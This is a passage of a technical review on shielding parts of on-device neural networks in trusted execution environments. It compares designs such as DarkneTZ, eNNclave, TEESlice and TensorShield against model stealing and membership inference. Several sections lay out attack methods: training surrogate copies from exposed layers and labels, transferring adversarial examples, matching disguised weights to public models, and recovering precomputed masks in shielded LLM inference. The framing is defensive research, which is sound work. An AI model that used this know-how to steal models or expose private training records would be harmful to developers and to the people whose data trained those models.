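This is an easy training problem because the attacker has to fit only one layer and knows that at least one layer, the original, fits every label. Each new label rules out some of the remaining candidate layers. Labels for pictures near the border between two classes rule out the most, so Tramèr and colleagues improved their copies by querying inputs for which the current copy's predictions were least certain.

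With 100 queries per unknown parameter, their copies of softmax models agreed with the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs. At that rate, copying the ResNet18 layer would take 5.13 million queries, or about 14 hours at 10 milliseconds each. An attacker who accepts a less faithful copy could stop much sooner.

Label-only access is a realistic assumption for apps. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps, covering eight kinds of task, and all of them returned only a label. They also limited their attacker to fewer queries than 1% of the training set's size. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100's 50,000 images, that is fewer than 500 queries, or about five per class.

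A language model's text output can be enough to copy a skill. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, fine-tuned a small language model on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this gain to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on only the highest token scores transferred 12% of the gain, training it on all the scores transferred 56%, and training it on solutions written by the fine-tuned model transferred 96%. An app that hides every score but shows users worked solutions would still give a thief the most useful of these three kinds of output.

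### Which aims the hidden layer frustrates

For an attacker who can read the features, the output setting determines which copies of the whole network are possible.

| Thief's aim | All scores returned | Only the label returned |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | All except a shift that never affects the scores | Exposed layers only |
| Same output for every input | Yes, after about 513 queries | No, because the scale remains unknown |
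| Agreement on realistic inputs | Yes, after about 513 queries | Improves with the number of labels |
| Good accuracy on the same task | Yes, after about 513 queries | Yes, with enough labels or the thief's own data |
| Features for another task | Yes, without any queries | Yes, without any queries |

A limit on queries would slow some of these attacks. If a trusted application answered 20 queries a day, collecting 513 full sets of scores would take 26 days, and collecting 5.13 million labels would take about 700 years. The limit would have to survive restarting the phone and reinstalling the app. A thief could spread the queries over many phones, because each one holds the same last layer. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that ordinary sentences work well as queries, so the trusted application couldn't rely on spotting unusual inputs.

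Limiting queries would not stop a thief who has their own labelled pictures. A rival in the grocery business can photograph tins and boxes, run the pictures through the exposed layers and train a new last layer on the correct labels, all without calling the trusted application. The new layer would not reproduce the original's mistakes, but this rival doesn't need it to. Someone who wants the features for a different task would discard the original last layer anyway.

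How much the thief gains depends on what the developer added to the exposed layers. If those layers are an unchanged public model, as in the clinic's case, the thief could have downloaded them anyway, and all of the developer's own work is in the hidden layer. But developers often fine-tune the whole network because the network then performs better. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained BERT-small to judge how two sentences relate, a task with three possible answers. Its accuracy was 45% when they trained only the last layer and 77% when they also fine-tuned the others. If a phone shielded only the last layer of the fully fine-tuned model, a thief could read the fine-tuned weights in all the other layers.

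## Tests of last-layer shielding against model stealing

An attacker with millions of labels could replace a hidden last layer almost perfectly, but an app may not answer that many queries. Zhang and colleagues tested how well an attacker could steal a model with only a few hundred. They reviewed 15 designs that split a network between a TEE and ordinary hardware, excluded five that did not fit their assumptions, and sorted the other ten into five groups by what they shield. They then attacked one design from each group. For the group that shields the last layers, they chose DarkneTZ and configured it to shield only the last layer.

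### How the attack works

The attacker in these tests can read every exposed layer, receives only the predicted class for each query and knows which public pre-trained model the developer started from. The attack has three phases:

1. The attacker works out the network's design, downloads a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent design, and overwrites its layers with the exposed ones. Against DarkneTZ, every layer of this copy except the last then has the developer's own weights.
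2. The attacker submits pictures to the protected network, records the labels and trains the copy to predict them. The result is the surrogate model.
3. The attacker runs a record through the surrogate model and reads its confidence scores, which the protected network would have withheld. A small classifier, trained on other records, uses these scores to decide whether the record was in the original's training set.

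The limit of 1% of the training set's size left the attacker fewer than 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Zhang and colleagues compared each design with two baselines, no shielding and full shielding. With no shielding, the attacker takes the whole network. With full shielding, the attacker has the same public model and number of labels, but none of the developer's weights. A partial shield can at best match full shielding, so that is the level of protection it should reach.

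The main results cover AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on four datasets, which makes twelve cases. The datasets are CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100; STL10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles; and UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the networks sorted into four racial groups.

### How good the copies were

The figures below are the share of test images that the attacker's copy classified correctly.

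| Network and data | Nothing shielded | Last layer shielded | Whole network shielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.91% | 87.55% | 19.88% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 81.63% | 70.11% | 15.41% |
| ResNet18, STL10 | 87.45% | 86.03% | 21.66% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 56.60% | 41.57% | 10.68% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | 90.01% | 88.74% | 48.62% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.95% | 87.76% | 14.62% |
| Average of all twelve cases | 84.16% | 78.35% | 24.27% |

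Zhang and colleagues divide each copy's accuracy by the accuracy under full shielding, then average the ratios over the twelve cases. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio is 87.55 / 19.88 = 4.40. The average is 3.92 with the last layer shielded and 4.28 with nothing shielded.

These ratios depend heavily on the baseline. On UTKFace, the copy of AlexNet was nearly as accurate as the original, but its ratio is only 1.83 because there are four classes and an attacker still got 48.62% right when the whole network was shielded. The average accuracies are easier to interpret. Hiding the last layer lowered the attacker's average accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, and hiding the whole network lowered it by 59.9, so hiding the last layer gave about a tenth of the protection of hiding the whole network.

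The attacker lost the most on CIFAR-100, between 9 and 15 points, compared with 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and about one point on STL10. This is probably because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so fewer than 500 labels provide only about five examples per class. A last layer that distinguishes thousands of products might be even harder to replace with the same number of labels.

The copies also reproduced many of the originals' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues report that with the last layer shielded, the copy predicted the same class as the original on 86% of test images on average, compared with 25% under full shielding. They also used the copies to prepare adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them. At least 95% of the examples made on a copy with a replaced last layer misled the original in every case, compared with between 7% and 26% under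 full shielding. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition app could therefore prepare the attack on a copy even if the developer had shielded the last layer.

Differences of a few points in these results mean little. An attacker who copies an unshielded network should have one that always agrees with the original, but the listed agreement for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is 95.40%, possibly because the attacker trained even this copy further on the queried labels. Such an effect is far too small to explain the gap between 78% and 24%.

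### Membership inference through the copy

Hiding the last layer did not stop membership inference either. The attack on the surrogate model was right 64.0% of the time on average, 1.28 times the 50% that Zhang and colleagues assumed for full shielding. With nothing shielded, it was right 69.6% of the time, 1.39 times that baseline. With the last layer shielded, the attack was most accurate for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, at 81.10%, just below the 82.75% without shielding.

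Mo and colleagues had reported an attack precision of 50.6% for a ResNet on the same dataset after they hid its last layer. Their attacker had to judge membership from what remained visible. The attacker in the newer test trained a substitute for the hidden layer and so regained a set of confidence scores. These are not the original layer's scores, but the substitute computes them from features that the developer's network learned from the private records.

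The surrogate models' accuracy shows how much of the trace was in the exposed layers. The copy of ResNet18 for CIFAR-100 was 41.3 percentage points more accurate on the original's training images than on other images, compared with a gap of about 39 points for the original. The public model had not been trained on the private images, so the copy's gap must have come almost entirely from the exposed layers. This fits Feldman and Zhang's evidence that most memorization happens before the last layer.

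The 50% baseline is too low, however, because the attacker can still ask a fully shielded network to classify the record in question. Zhang and colleagues reason that full shielding leaves the attacker with a public model that contains nothing about the private records. The networks in the membership tests had overfitted badly, with nearly 100% accuracy on training images and between 48% and 93% on test images. By the gap attack's formula, an attacker who only checks whether the predicted class is correct would be right 61.0% of the time on average at those accuracies.

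By that standard, exposing all but the last layer added only about three points on average, not 14. In six cases, including all four with AlexNet, the simple gap attack would have done at least as well as the attack on the surrogate model. In the other six, all with ResNet18 or VGG16, the surrogate model gave the attacker an extra 5 to 14 points, so the exposed layers of those networks did reveal more than their labels.

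The other four designs performed about as badly as DarkneTZ.

| Design | What it shields | Copy's accuracy, relative to full shielding | Membership accuracy, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Nothing | 4.28× | 1.39× |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92× | 1.28× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03× | 1.34× |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values | 3.91× | 1.25× |
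| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; multiplies the other weights by a secret number | 3.76× | 1.16× |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear functions; disguises the convolutional weights | 4.28× | 1.39× |

ShadowNet's disguise failed because the attacker could compare the disguised weights with the public model's. Fine-tuning had changed the weights so little that the comparison revealed the original position of over 95% of the filters, the small grids of weights that make up a convolutional layer.

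### How much a developer would have to shield

The obvious remedy is to shield more layers. Zhang and colleagues extended the shield backward from the output in steps, repeated the whole attack each time, and recorded the smallest shield that made the attack no more successful than it was against a fully shielded network. They measured the shield's size as the percentage of the network's arithmetic operations that run inside the TEE.

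| Network | Attack to stop | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Membership inference | 15.78% | 15.78% | 15.78% | 15.78% |
| AlexNet | Model stealing | 100% | 100% | 39.44% | 39.44% |
| ResNet18 | Membership inference | 23.97% | 23.97% | 23.97% | 23.97% |
| ResNet18 | Model stealing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37.46% |
| VGG16 | Membership inference | 9.03% | 21.07% | 6.02% | 3.01% |
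| VGG16 | Model stealing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69.23% |

On average, a developer would have to shield 16.51% of the computation to stop this membership attack and 82.13% to stop model stealing. In eight of the twelve cases, only shielding the whole network stopped model stealing. Two larger networks, ResNet34 and VGG19, gave similar averages of 27.67% for the membership attack and 83.63% for model stealing.

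These tests are the most direct evidence that preventing membership inference and preventing model stealing need different shielding. Shielding layers that defeats a membership attack can leave most of the network's value exposed. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, shielding 15.78% of the computation would have reduced this membership attack to guessing, but a thief could still have made a better copy than under full shielding.

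The results also give some support to starting at the output. When the developer shielded layers from the input end instead, stopping the membership attack required shielding 68.46% of the computation, four times as much as when starting at the output. Stopping model stealing required shielding 94.88%, only slightly more than when starting at the output.

But 16.51% of the computation is far more than the last layer. For ResNet18 with 100 classes, the last layer takes

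2 × 512 × 100 = 102,400 operations

The usual version of ResNet18 for CIFAR images takes about 1.1 billion operations, and the last layer accounts for roughly 0.01% of them. The 23.97% in the table matches the share of operations in the last of the network's four groups of convolutional layers. That group contains about three quarters of the network's weights. At four bytes per weight, the group needs about 32 MiB, but the trusted application on the HiKey 960 had 14 MiB.

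A developer also can't predict how much of the network to shield without running the attack. AlexNet needed complete shielding on CIFAR-10 but only 39.44% on STL10, and neither the network's design nor the number of classes explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training the whole network on private data before deciding which layers to hide. By then, every layer contains some information from that data. Their design, TEESlice, decides what to hide before training on private data.

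### How firm are the two percentages?

The average figure for model stealing stays at 82.13% when the attacker's success is measured as the share of images on which the copy agrees with the original. It rises to about 95% when success is measured as the share of adversarial examples that transfer.

The figure for membership inference is much less stable. One trained classifier's accuracy falls to 50% when 16.51% of the computation is shielded. An attack that also used the surrogate model's gradients gave the same result for AlexNet. But Zhang and colleagues also measured how much more accurate the surrogate model was on the original's training images than on other images. Removing that difference would require shielding about 76% of the computation on average over the same twelve cases. Removing the corresponding difference in confidence would require shielding about 92%.

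A classifier's accuracy can fall to 50% while a difference remains, for example because it learned its threshold on other data. Some of the remaining differences may be too small to help an attacker much, so 76% and 92% could overstate what a developer needs. Still, the gap between 16.51% and 82.13% depends partly on the choice of membership attack. It is safer to conclude that protecting the weights requires shielding most or all of the network, and that protecting the training records requires shielding at least several layers and possibly far more.

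The 100% entries mean that every partial shield tested left the thief better off than full shielding did, by more than a set tolerance, but they do not show how much better off. A smaller shield might be enough for a developer who could accept a thief making a moderately good copy.

The baseline for stealing may also be too low. When ResNet18 was fully shielded, the thief's copy classified 19.88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, only about twice the rate of random guessing, even though the thief started from a public pre-trained model. A thief who kept the public model's features fixed and trained only a new last layer might do better with so few labels. A higher baseline would lower the ratio of 3.92 and could lower the 82.13%. It would not change the finding that a thief who read all but the last layer of that network made a copy with 87.55% accuracy.

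A larger budget would also raise the baseline. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries between 50 and 30,000, but only for full shielding and TEESlice, so they don't show how quickly the advantage of reading the exposed layers shrinks. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) allowed the attacker up to 10% of the training data and found that an unprotected network gave 2.60 times the accuracy of a fully shielded one, instead of 4.28. It reports ratios of 2.44 for Magnitude, 2.25 for SOTER and 1.95 for ShadowNet, but didn't retest DarkneTZ. These results are weak evidence, because the paper's abstract still contains a note to replace a figure with the real value. The paper also reports a ratio of 0.56 for its own defence, although an attacker could reach 1.00 by ignoring the disguised weights and attacking the network as if it were fully shielded.

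### Would a network trained from scratch be safer?

Every network in the benchmark started as a public pre-trained model that the attacker also had, so Zhang and colleagues did not test networks trained from scratch. They argue that earlier designs looked secure because their designers had tested them against attackers without a public model.

The public model probably matters little when only the last layer is shielded. The attacker takes every other layer from the device, and a public model for a different task has a last layer for different classes, so the attacker has to learn a new last layer from the labels. Training the protected model from scratch would not make that step harder, since its exposed layers would still supply features that suit the task.

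The public model matters more when the shield covers many layers, because it gives the attacker a good first guess at the hidden ones. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a public layer can often replace a fine-tuned one. If the developer had trained from scratch, a public layer would not match the features that the exposed layers produce. The attacker would then have to learn several layers from a few hundred labels, and a shield much smaller than 82.13% might be enough, though only a new test could show whether it is.

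All the main tests used image classifiers with at most 100 classes, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to results for a speech recognizer or a classifier with thousands of classes. Last-layer shielding should still be weak against model stealing wherever the exposed layers compute useful features and the shielded layer is easy to relearn.

### Did DarkneTZ promise to stop model stealing?

Mo and colleagues never measured model stealing, so a copy with 87.55% accuracy does not contradict any of their results. Zhang and colleagues picked DarkneTZ for the benchmark because other researchers regarded it as the best design for protecting training data.

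The reply is only partly convincing, since Mo and colleagues promised in their introduction to protect the model as well. Later surveys differ on this. Huang and colleagues describe DarkneTZ as a way to reduce privacy risks by shielding the layers most sensitive to those risks, which is close to what Mo and colleagues tested. Tsiatsikas and colleagues list model stealing alongside membership inference as a problem that DarkneTZ addresses. A developer who relied on that description to protect an expensive network would be taking a risk, because the original experiments never examined model stealing.

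### Hiding weights throughout the network

In *TensorShield*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) question the idea of shielding one end of a network. They argue that the ability to decide between classes, which is what a thief wants, need not be in the first or last layers. They propose finding the weights that matter most to a thief, wherever they are, and shielding only those.

They work with tensors, which here are the separate blocks of weights within a network, such as the weights of one convolutional layer. Each tensor gets a score:

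criticality = average contribution to lowering the loss × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The first factor measures how much the changes to the tensor's weights during training reduced the loss, averaged over the weights so that large tensors don't score higher just because of their size. For the second factor, Sun and colleagues compare heat maps that show which parts of an image influence the decision in the developer's network and in the public one.

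In an invented example, two tensors each have a contribution of 0.5, but one has a similarity of 0.9 to its public counterpart and the other 0.2. Their scores are 0.05 and 0.40. The first tensor is important to the network, but hiding it achieves little because an attacker can download something almost as good. Scoring by importance alone would treat the two alike.

Sun and colleagues then rank the tensors and simulate the theft with the highest-scoring ones hidden. Their attacker, like that of Zhang and colleagues, has a public model, the exposed weights and labels for a number of images equal to at most 1% of the training set's size. They look for a set of hidden tensors that keeps the copy's accuracy within about one percentage point of its accuracy under full shielding. To save time, they judge each set by how fast the copy's loss falls early in training instead of completing all 100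 passes through the data.

The paper's most direct comparison with DarkneTZ used ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. When DarkneTZ shielded the last four layers, which contained over 85% of the network's weights, the attacker still made a better copy than under full shielding. Hiding about 8% of the weights, in tensors from both early and late layers, made the copy about as poor as full shielding did. The number of hidden weights is therefore a poor measure of protection. An attacker who has the early layers, which contain few weights but do much of the computation, can use the public model to fill in the large later ones.

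The result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding for the same architecture and dataset, where no partial shield starting from the output end was enough. However, the two groups attacked different trained models. Sun and colleagues' ResNet18 classified 60.72% of the test images correctly, compared with about 80% for the one in the earlier benchmark.

Across four network designs and four datasets, copies stolen from models protected by TensorShield were on average 1.03 times as accurate as those stolen under full shielding, and membership inference stayed at the baseline. Compared with DarkneTZ and Serdab together, TensorShield reduced the copies' accuracy by 28.54% on average. Sun and colleagues also found that shielding only the last layer often sufficed against membership inference for simple networks, but not for more complex ones. This partly supports the original DarkneTZ claim, but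 for a narrower range of networks.

Sun and colleagues simulated an attack to choose which tensors TensorShield hides, then tested it with the same kind of attack, which partly accounts for its success. A thief with more labels, or one who trains the missing tensors differently, could do better than they reported. About 92% of the ResNet18's weights remained readable, and a small query budget limits how well a thief can use them. The comparison with DarkneTZ is better supported than the claim of full protection, because it requires only one successful attack on the four shielded layers.

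### Transformers and language models

There is less evidence for transformers, the design behind most language models. Zhang and colleagues tested one, BART, on three language tasks. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, a thief's copy was right 92.55% of the time with nothing shielded and 50.92% with everything shielded. The averages over the three tasks were 81.46% and 56.05%. They left DarkneTZ out of this comparison, so the results show how much full shielding helps but not how much shielding only the last layer would. Sun and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work.

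Tsiatsikas and colleagues include language models among those that DarkneTZ protects, but Mo and colleagues tested its privacy only on image classifiers. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes DarkneTZ as an early design that splits a network without disguising the exposed weights. It also reviews later designs such as TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the rows and columns of a transformer's weights and uses the TEE to pass correctly ordered activations from one layer to the next. These designs address the weakness exposed by the benchmark, that a thief can immediately use weights left readable. However, an attack called ArrowMatch recovers shuffled and rescaled weights by matching them to a public model, much as Zhang and colleagues did with ShadowNet.

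Hiding the last layer probably protects a language model even less than an image classifier, for two reasons. First, many small language models use the same table of weights to read tokens at the input and to score them at the output. If the developer leaves the first layer exposed, the thief can read the last layer's weights there. Second, developers who fine-tune a public language model often leave its last layer unchanged, because the list of tokens stays the same. The thief can then download that layer from the public model and needs no labels to train a replacement.

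## Designs that expose only public layers

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures in their benchmark to the order in which developers work. A developer usually downloads a public pre-trained model, fine-tunes all of it on private records and only then chooses which layers to shield. By that point private training has changed every layer, so an exposed weight is a sum:

weight on the device = public weight + change from private training

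An attacker who knows the public model can subtract its weights from the exposed ones to recover the developer's changes, which the developer wanted to hide. Zheng and colleagues note that these changes are usually small. But when the developer hid only the last layer, the changes in the exposed layers were enough for an attacker's copies to reach 78% accuracy on average.

Shielding more layers still leaves the exposed ones trained on private data. A developer can instead take the exposed layers from a public model and freeze them before private training starts. An attacker who reads them then finds only weights that anyone could have downloaded. This protection follows from the network's design, however many weights are hidden, so nobody has to test it against each attack. If the developer fine-tunes the exposed layers on private data even briefly, the design no longer ensures this protection.

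### Public early layers, private last layers

*eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020), published in the same year as DarkneTZ, is the design most similar to it that exposes only public layers. It also runs the early layers outside the TEE and the last layers inside, and the TEE returns only a class label. But Schlögl and Böhme took the early layers from a public model, froze them and trained only the last layers on private data. Everything an attacker can read outside the TEE is therefore either public or something they could compute themselves by running an input through the public layers.

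Schlögl and Böhme had two uses in mind. A company might install face recognition on its laptops and want to prevent anyone who steals one from learning who works there. A security firm might sell a spam filter that runs on the customer's computers without the firm seeing the emails or the customer seeing the weights. They could not assemble the face data they needed, so they tested image recognition on photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene instead.

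The TEE was Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program's memory on a PC or server, with about 120 MB of protected memory available. The image classifier was a VGG-16 with about 14 million public weights and 5 million private ones. The private weights were in three fully connected layers at the end.

| Data behind the public layers | Private task | Accuracy, all layers retrained | Accuracy, only last layers retrained |
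|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Indoor scenes | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Places, a collection of scene photographs | Indoor scenes | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Book reviews | Star ratings of CD reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% |

Freezing the public layers lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The text result is weak evidence because the test set had only 200 reviews, so 1.5 points is a difference of three reviews.

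Inference on an image took 1.3 seconds, 17 times as long as without the TEE, and SGX start-up took more than half of that time. The text classifier took 65 times as long, or 23 times if the start-up time is spread over many emails.

Zhang and colleagues report a far larger loss of accuracy. Their own version of eNNclave lost an average of 34% on the networks and datasets in their benchmark, so they left the design out of their comparison. The gap may come from the number of layers retrained. Zhang and colleagues kept only the last layer private, and a single layer can only reweight the public features, whereas the three layers that Schlögl and Böhme retrained can combine them in new ways. A loss of this size is plausible, since the BERT-small classifier that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested lost 32 points when they trained only its last layer.

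The 34% may also be a misprint for 3.4%. The same passage describes it as about ten times the loss of the rival design, TEESlice, but that loss was 0.34%, so the real ratio is a hundred. A loss of 3.4% would fit the stated factor and would be close to Schlögl and Böhme's own results, which were losses of 3% to 4.5% of the original accuracy. Either way, a developer should measure the loss on their own task before ruling the design out.

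Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests of retraining only the last layer suggest that freezing also helps against membership inference. But freezing makes model stealing easier, because the thief knows exactly which features enter the private layers, whereas a thief facing a fully shielded, fine-tuned network has to guess them. If the TEE returned all the scores and only the last layer were private, the thief could recover that layer from the answers by solving equations. eNNclave makes this harder by returning only labels and keeping several layers private.

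### Small private slices in a public network

With TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues tried to regain the lost accuracy without exposing anything private. They spread the private weights through the whole network in small pieces, called slices, and left the public layers between them unchanged. A developer trains such a network as follows:

1. Download a public pre-trained model, called the backbone, and freeze it.
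2. Add slices that connect backbone layers fewer than three layers apart. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.
3. Multiply the output of each slice by a number of its own, the importance scalar, and pass the result to the next backbone layer.
4. Train the slices and their scalars together on the private data, with a loss that penalises both mistakes and complexity.
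5. Remove every slice whose scalar is below a threshold, set at 0.05.
6. Measure the accuracy. If it is above 99% of what an ordinary fine-tuned network achieves, save the model, remove the slices with the smallest scalars and retrain. Otherwise, retrain without removing anything.
7. Repeat step 6 for a fixed number of rounds and use the last saved model.

If the ordinary network is 90% accurate, pruning continues as long as the sliced network's accuracy stays above 89.1%. A slice with a scalar of 0.06 adds little to the result and would be pruned early, while one with a scalar of 0.6 would probably stay.

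On the device, TEESlice runs the slices in the TEE and the heavy backbone layers on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU). In eNNclave, data enters the TEE once and leaves only as a label, but TEESlice has to send a slice's output back to the GPU for the next backbone layer. An attacker who could read the numbers entering and leaving a slice could solve for its weights, just as they could for a hidden last layer. Schlögl and Böhme had already warned that passing data out of the TEE between layers lets an attacker tackle one layer at a time.

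The TEE therefore masks the data. It rounds the activation *h* to whole numbers, adds a list of random numbers *r* and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*. The GPU multiplies the masked list by the public weights W, and the TEE then subtracts the effect of the mask:

W(h + r) − Wr = Wh

Suppose a hypothetical layer computes 3 times its first input plus 2 times its second, with *p* = 257. The private activation is (5, 4), so the correct output is 23. Adding the mask (255, 90) gives (260, 94), which is (3, 94) after taking remainders modulo 257. The GPU returns 3 × 3 + 2 × 94 = 197. The mask contributes 3 × 255 + 2 × 90 = 945, which has remainder 174, so the TEE subtracts 174 from 197 and gets 23. The GPU receives only 3 and 94, which reveal nothing about 5 and 4 if the mask is random and fresh each time.

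This saves work only if the developer computes Wr in advance or the TEE does so while idle. It also works only for multiplication by fixed weights, so the TEE has to run the backbone's non-linear functions too.

Whoever controls the GPU could return false results, so the TEE checks them with Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE draws a random vector *s* and calculates s × W once, in advance. For each result *y* that should equal W × h, it compares the single numbers s × y and (s × W) × h, which are very unlikely to match if *y* is wrong. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the check takes 1,024 multiplications, while repeating the GPU's work would take 262,144.

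### How well TEESlice protects, and at what cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the same attacks on TEESlice as on DarkneTZ and the other designs. The attacker's copies of TEESlice models were right 29.1% of the time on average, compared with 24.3% when the whole network was in the TEE. The ratio of the two accuracies averaged 1.23 across the twelve cases. The worst case was VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the copy's accuracy was 30.87% instead of 14.62%. In four cases the copy was less accurate than under full shielding.

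Knowing where the slices were did not always help the attacker in these tests. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, an attacker who ignored the slices and started from the plain backbone made a copy with 18.44% accuracy instead of 9.78%. Zhang and colleagues tried three starting points. Taking the most successful one in each case raises the average to 32.7%, still far below the 78% for a hidden last layer. They also gave the attacker up to 30,000 labels on CIFAR-100 and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding.

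The doubt about the fully shielded baseline applies here too. An attacker who froze the public backbone and trained only a new last layer might make better copies, especially because TEESlice's backbone is known to suit the task.

The membership attack was exactly 50% accurate in all twelve cases, the same as the baseline for full shielding. Neither figure includes what the gap attack could learn from the predicted class.

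TEESlice achieved this while shielding an average of 4.95% of the computation. Extending a shield backwards from the last layer required 82.13% to stop model stealing. TEESlice's share ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on the two CIFAR datasets. Every sliced network used a ResNet18 backbone, whichever network it replaced, so the range probably reflects the size of the original network more than that of the slices. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, added two larger networks. The average share fell to 3.44%, while the thief's relative accuracy rose to 1.32 times the baseline.

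Excluding AlexNet, the average loss was 0.34% of the original network's accuracy. AlexNet improved because the ResNet18 backbone is a more capable network. Some losses were larger. ResNet18 itself fell from 79.94% to 76.79% on CIFAR-100, although the pruning rule should have kept it above 79.1%.

For speed, Zhang and colleagues used a desktop computer with SGX and a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card.

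| Original network | Whole network in SGX | TEESlice | Unprotected, on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 images per second | 41–86 | 495 |
| ResNet18 | 7.7 | 47–65 | 289 |
| VGG16 | 1.6 | 42–73 | 103 |

TEESlice was 18 times as fast as full shielding on average. Part of this gain comes from replacing a slow network with a faster one. The speed-up was 27 to 47 times for VGG16, but only 6 to 8.5 times for ResNet18, where the original network is also the backbone.

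Protection also takes more time than its small share of the computation suggests. The GPU's work took only 3% of the total time. The slices took 40%, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 36%, and the non-linear functions in the TEE took 21%.

These results come from SGX, and a phone with TrustZone could behave differently. Li and colleagues measured 32 to 64 MB of protected memory in use, two to four times the 14 MiB available to a trusted application on the HiKey 960. eNNclave's private layers would need about 20 MB if all were loaded at once. Either design would need further compression or a board with more secure memory.

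### What the condition demands

A developer who has already fine-tuned a whole network has to go back to a public model and train again, rather than just divide the existing network differently. They also need a public model whose features suit the task. The image tests used everyday objects, animals and faces, for which good public models are easy to find. A classifier for images from an unusual medical scanner might need many more slices to reach the same accuracy, or might never reach it.

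The design protects only what the developer added to the backbone. That suits the hospital, which privately adapts a public model to its patients' photographs. It doesn't help a company that spent its money on training the backbone itself, because exposing those layers would give away the valuable part. For such a company, *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts weights of the base model as well as the additions to it, with the keys in a TEE. It is meant to resist known methods of recovering weights in practice, but offers no formal guarantee. Disguising private weights also leaves an attacker something to decipher, whereas a public backbone contains no secret to recover. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* lists several designs that disguise weights, including LoRO, which adds a secret mask to the exposed weights.

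People whose records were used to train the public model get no protection from these designs, because anyone can download that model and run a white-box membership attack on it.

Masking can also fail. Some designs for partly shielding language models build all their masks from a small set computed in advance, so an attacker who collects enough masked data can work out the secrets behind the masks. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) showed this in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, recovering the secrets for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

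### Shielded adapters for language models

Developers of language models often keep the public weights frozen anyway, because fine-tuning billions of them is expensive. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a layer's weights W as they are and trains two thin tables of weights, A and B, beside them:

output = Wh + λB(Ah)

A reduces the activation *h* to a few numbers, B expands them to full length, and the constant λ scales the result. If the layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W contains 589,824 weights. If A reduces *h* to four numbers, A and B together contain 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. This pair, called an adapter, can serve as a slice. The developer shields the adapters and exposes the public model.

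*A Fast, Performant, Secure Distributed Training Framework For Large Language Model* (2024) describes a system that keeps the adapters and the non-linear layers in SGX and sends masked data to a GPU. Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice in a similar way. They found importance scalars hard to train in such large models, so they pruned the adapters with the smallest sums of absolute weights.

Attention complicates the masking, because a transformer multiplies two lists that both depend on the input, called queries and keys. If the TEE masks the query *q* with *r* and the key *k* with *t*, the GPU calculates

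(q + r)(k + t) = qk + qt + rk + rt

The TEE needs only *qk*. It can compute *rt* in advance, but it has to compute *qt* and *rk* during inference, which takes at least as much work as multiplying *q* by *k* directly. Li and colleagues therefore replaced some of the attention steps with simpler ones that multiply only by fixed weights. Replacing all of them would have lowered accuracy considerably, so they used training to determine which ones to replace.

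The adapter version was tested on four vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models but classify images. On average, the adapters that remained after pruning accounted for 0.089% of the computation, and accuracy fell by 0.235%. This experiment measured only accuracy and computation, so the case for the adapter version's security rests on its design. In a stealing attack on a version of BART protected by TEESlice, the stolen copies were right 55.49% of the time, about the same as under full shielding.

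More recent work treats adapters as a natural part to protect. *SecureInfer* (2025) lists them among the parts of a language model most vulnerable to an attacker who can watch the GPU. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) shows how much of a model's value an adapter can hold, using adapters trained to extract a customer's wishes from conversations about hotels and restaurants. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the adapter raised the share of completely correct answers from about 17% to 65.75%, so a thief who took only the public model would not get that improvement.

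Their system runs the adapter and the public model together in Intel TDX, a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine on a server, because the customer's text also needed protection. The 8-billion-parameter model produced about two tokens per second on the server's processor, compared with 72 on a GPU with its own TEE. For comparison, they describe LoRATEE, a split design that keeps private adapters in a TEE and runs the public model's linear layers on an ordinary GPU.

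An attacker can still try to copy a shielded adapter by using its answers. *VeilTune* (2026), which studies two parties fine-tuning an adapter together, counts any model whose predictions agree with the adapter's as a stolen copy. It also considers a party that slips public sentences into the training batches to get extra answers. An app that generates text reveals even more with each query, as Nie and colleagues showed by copying a fine-tuned mathematics model.

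## Can TrustZone now hold the whole model?

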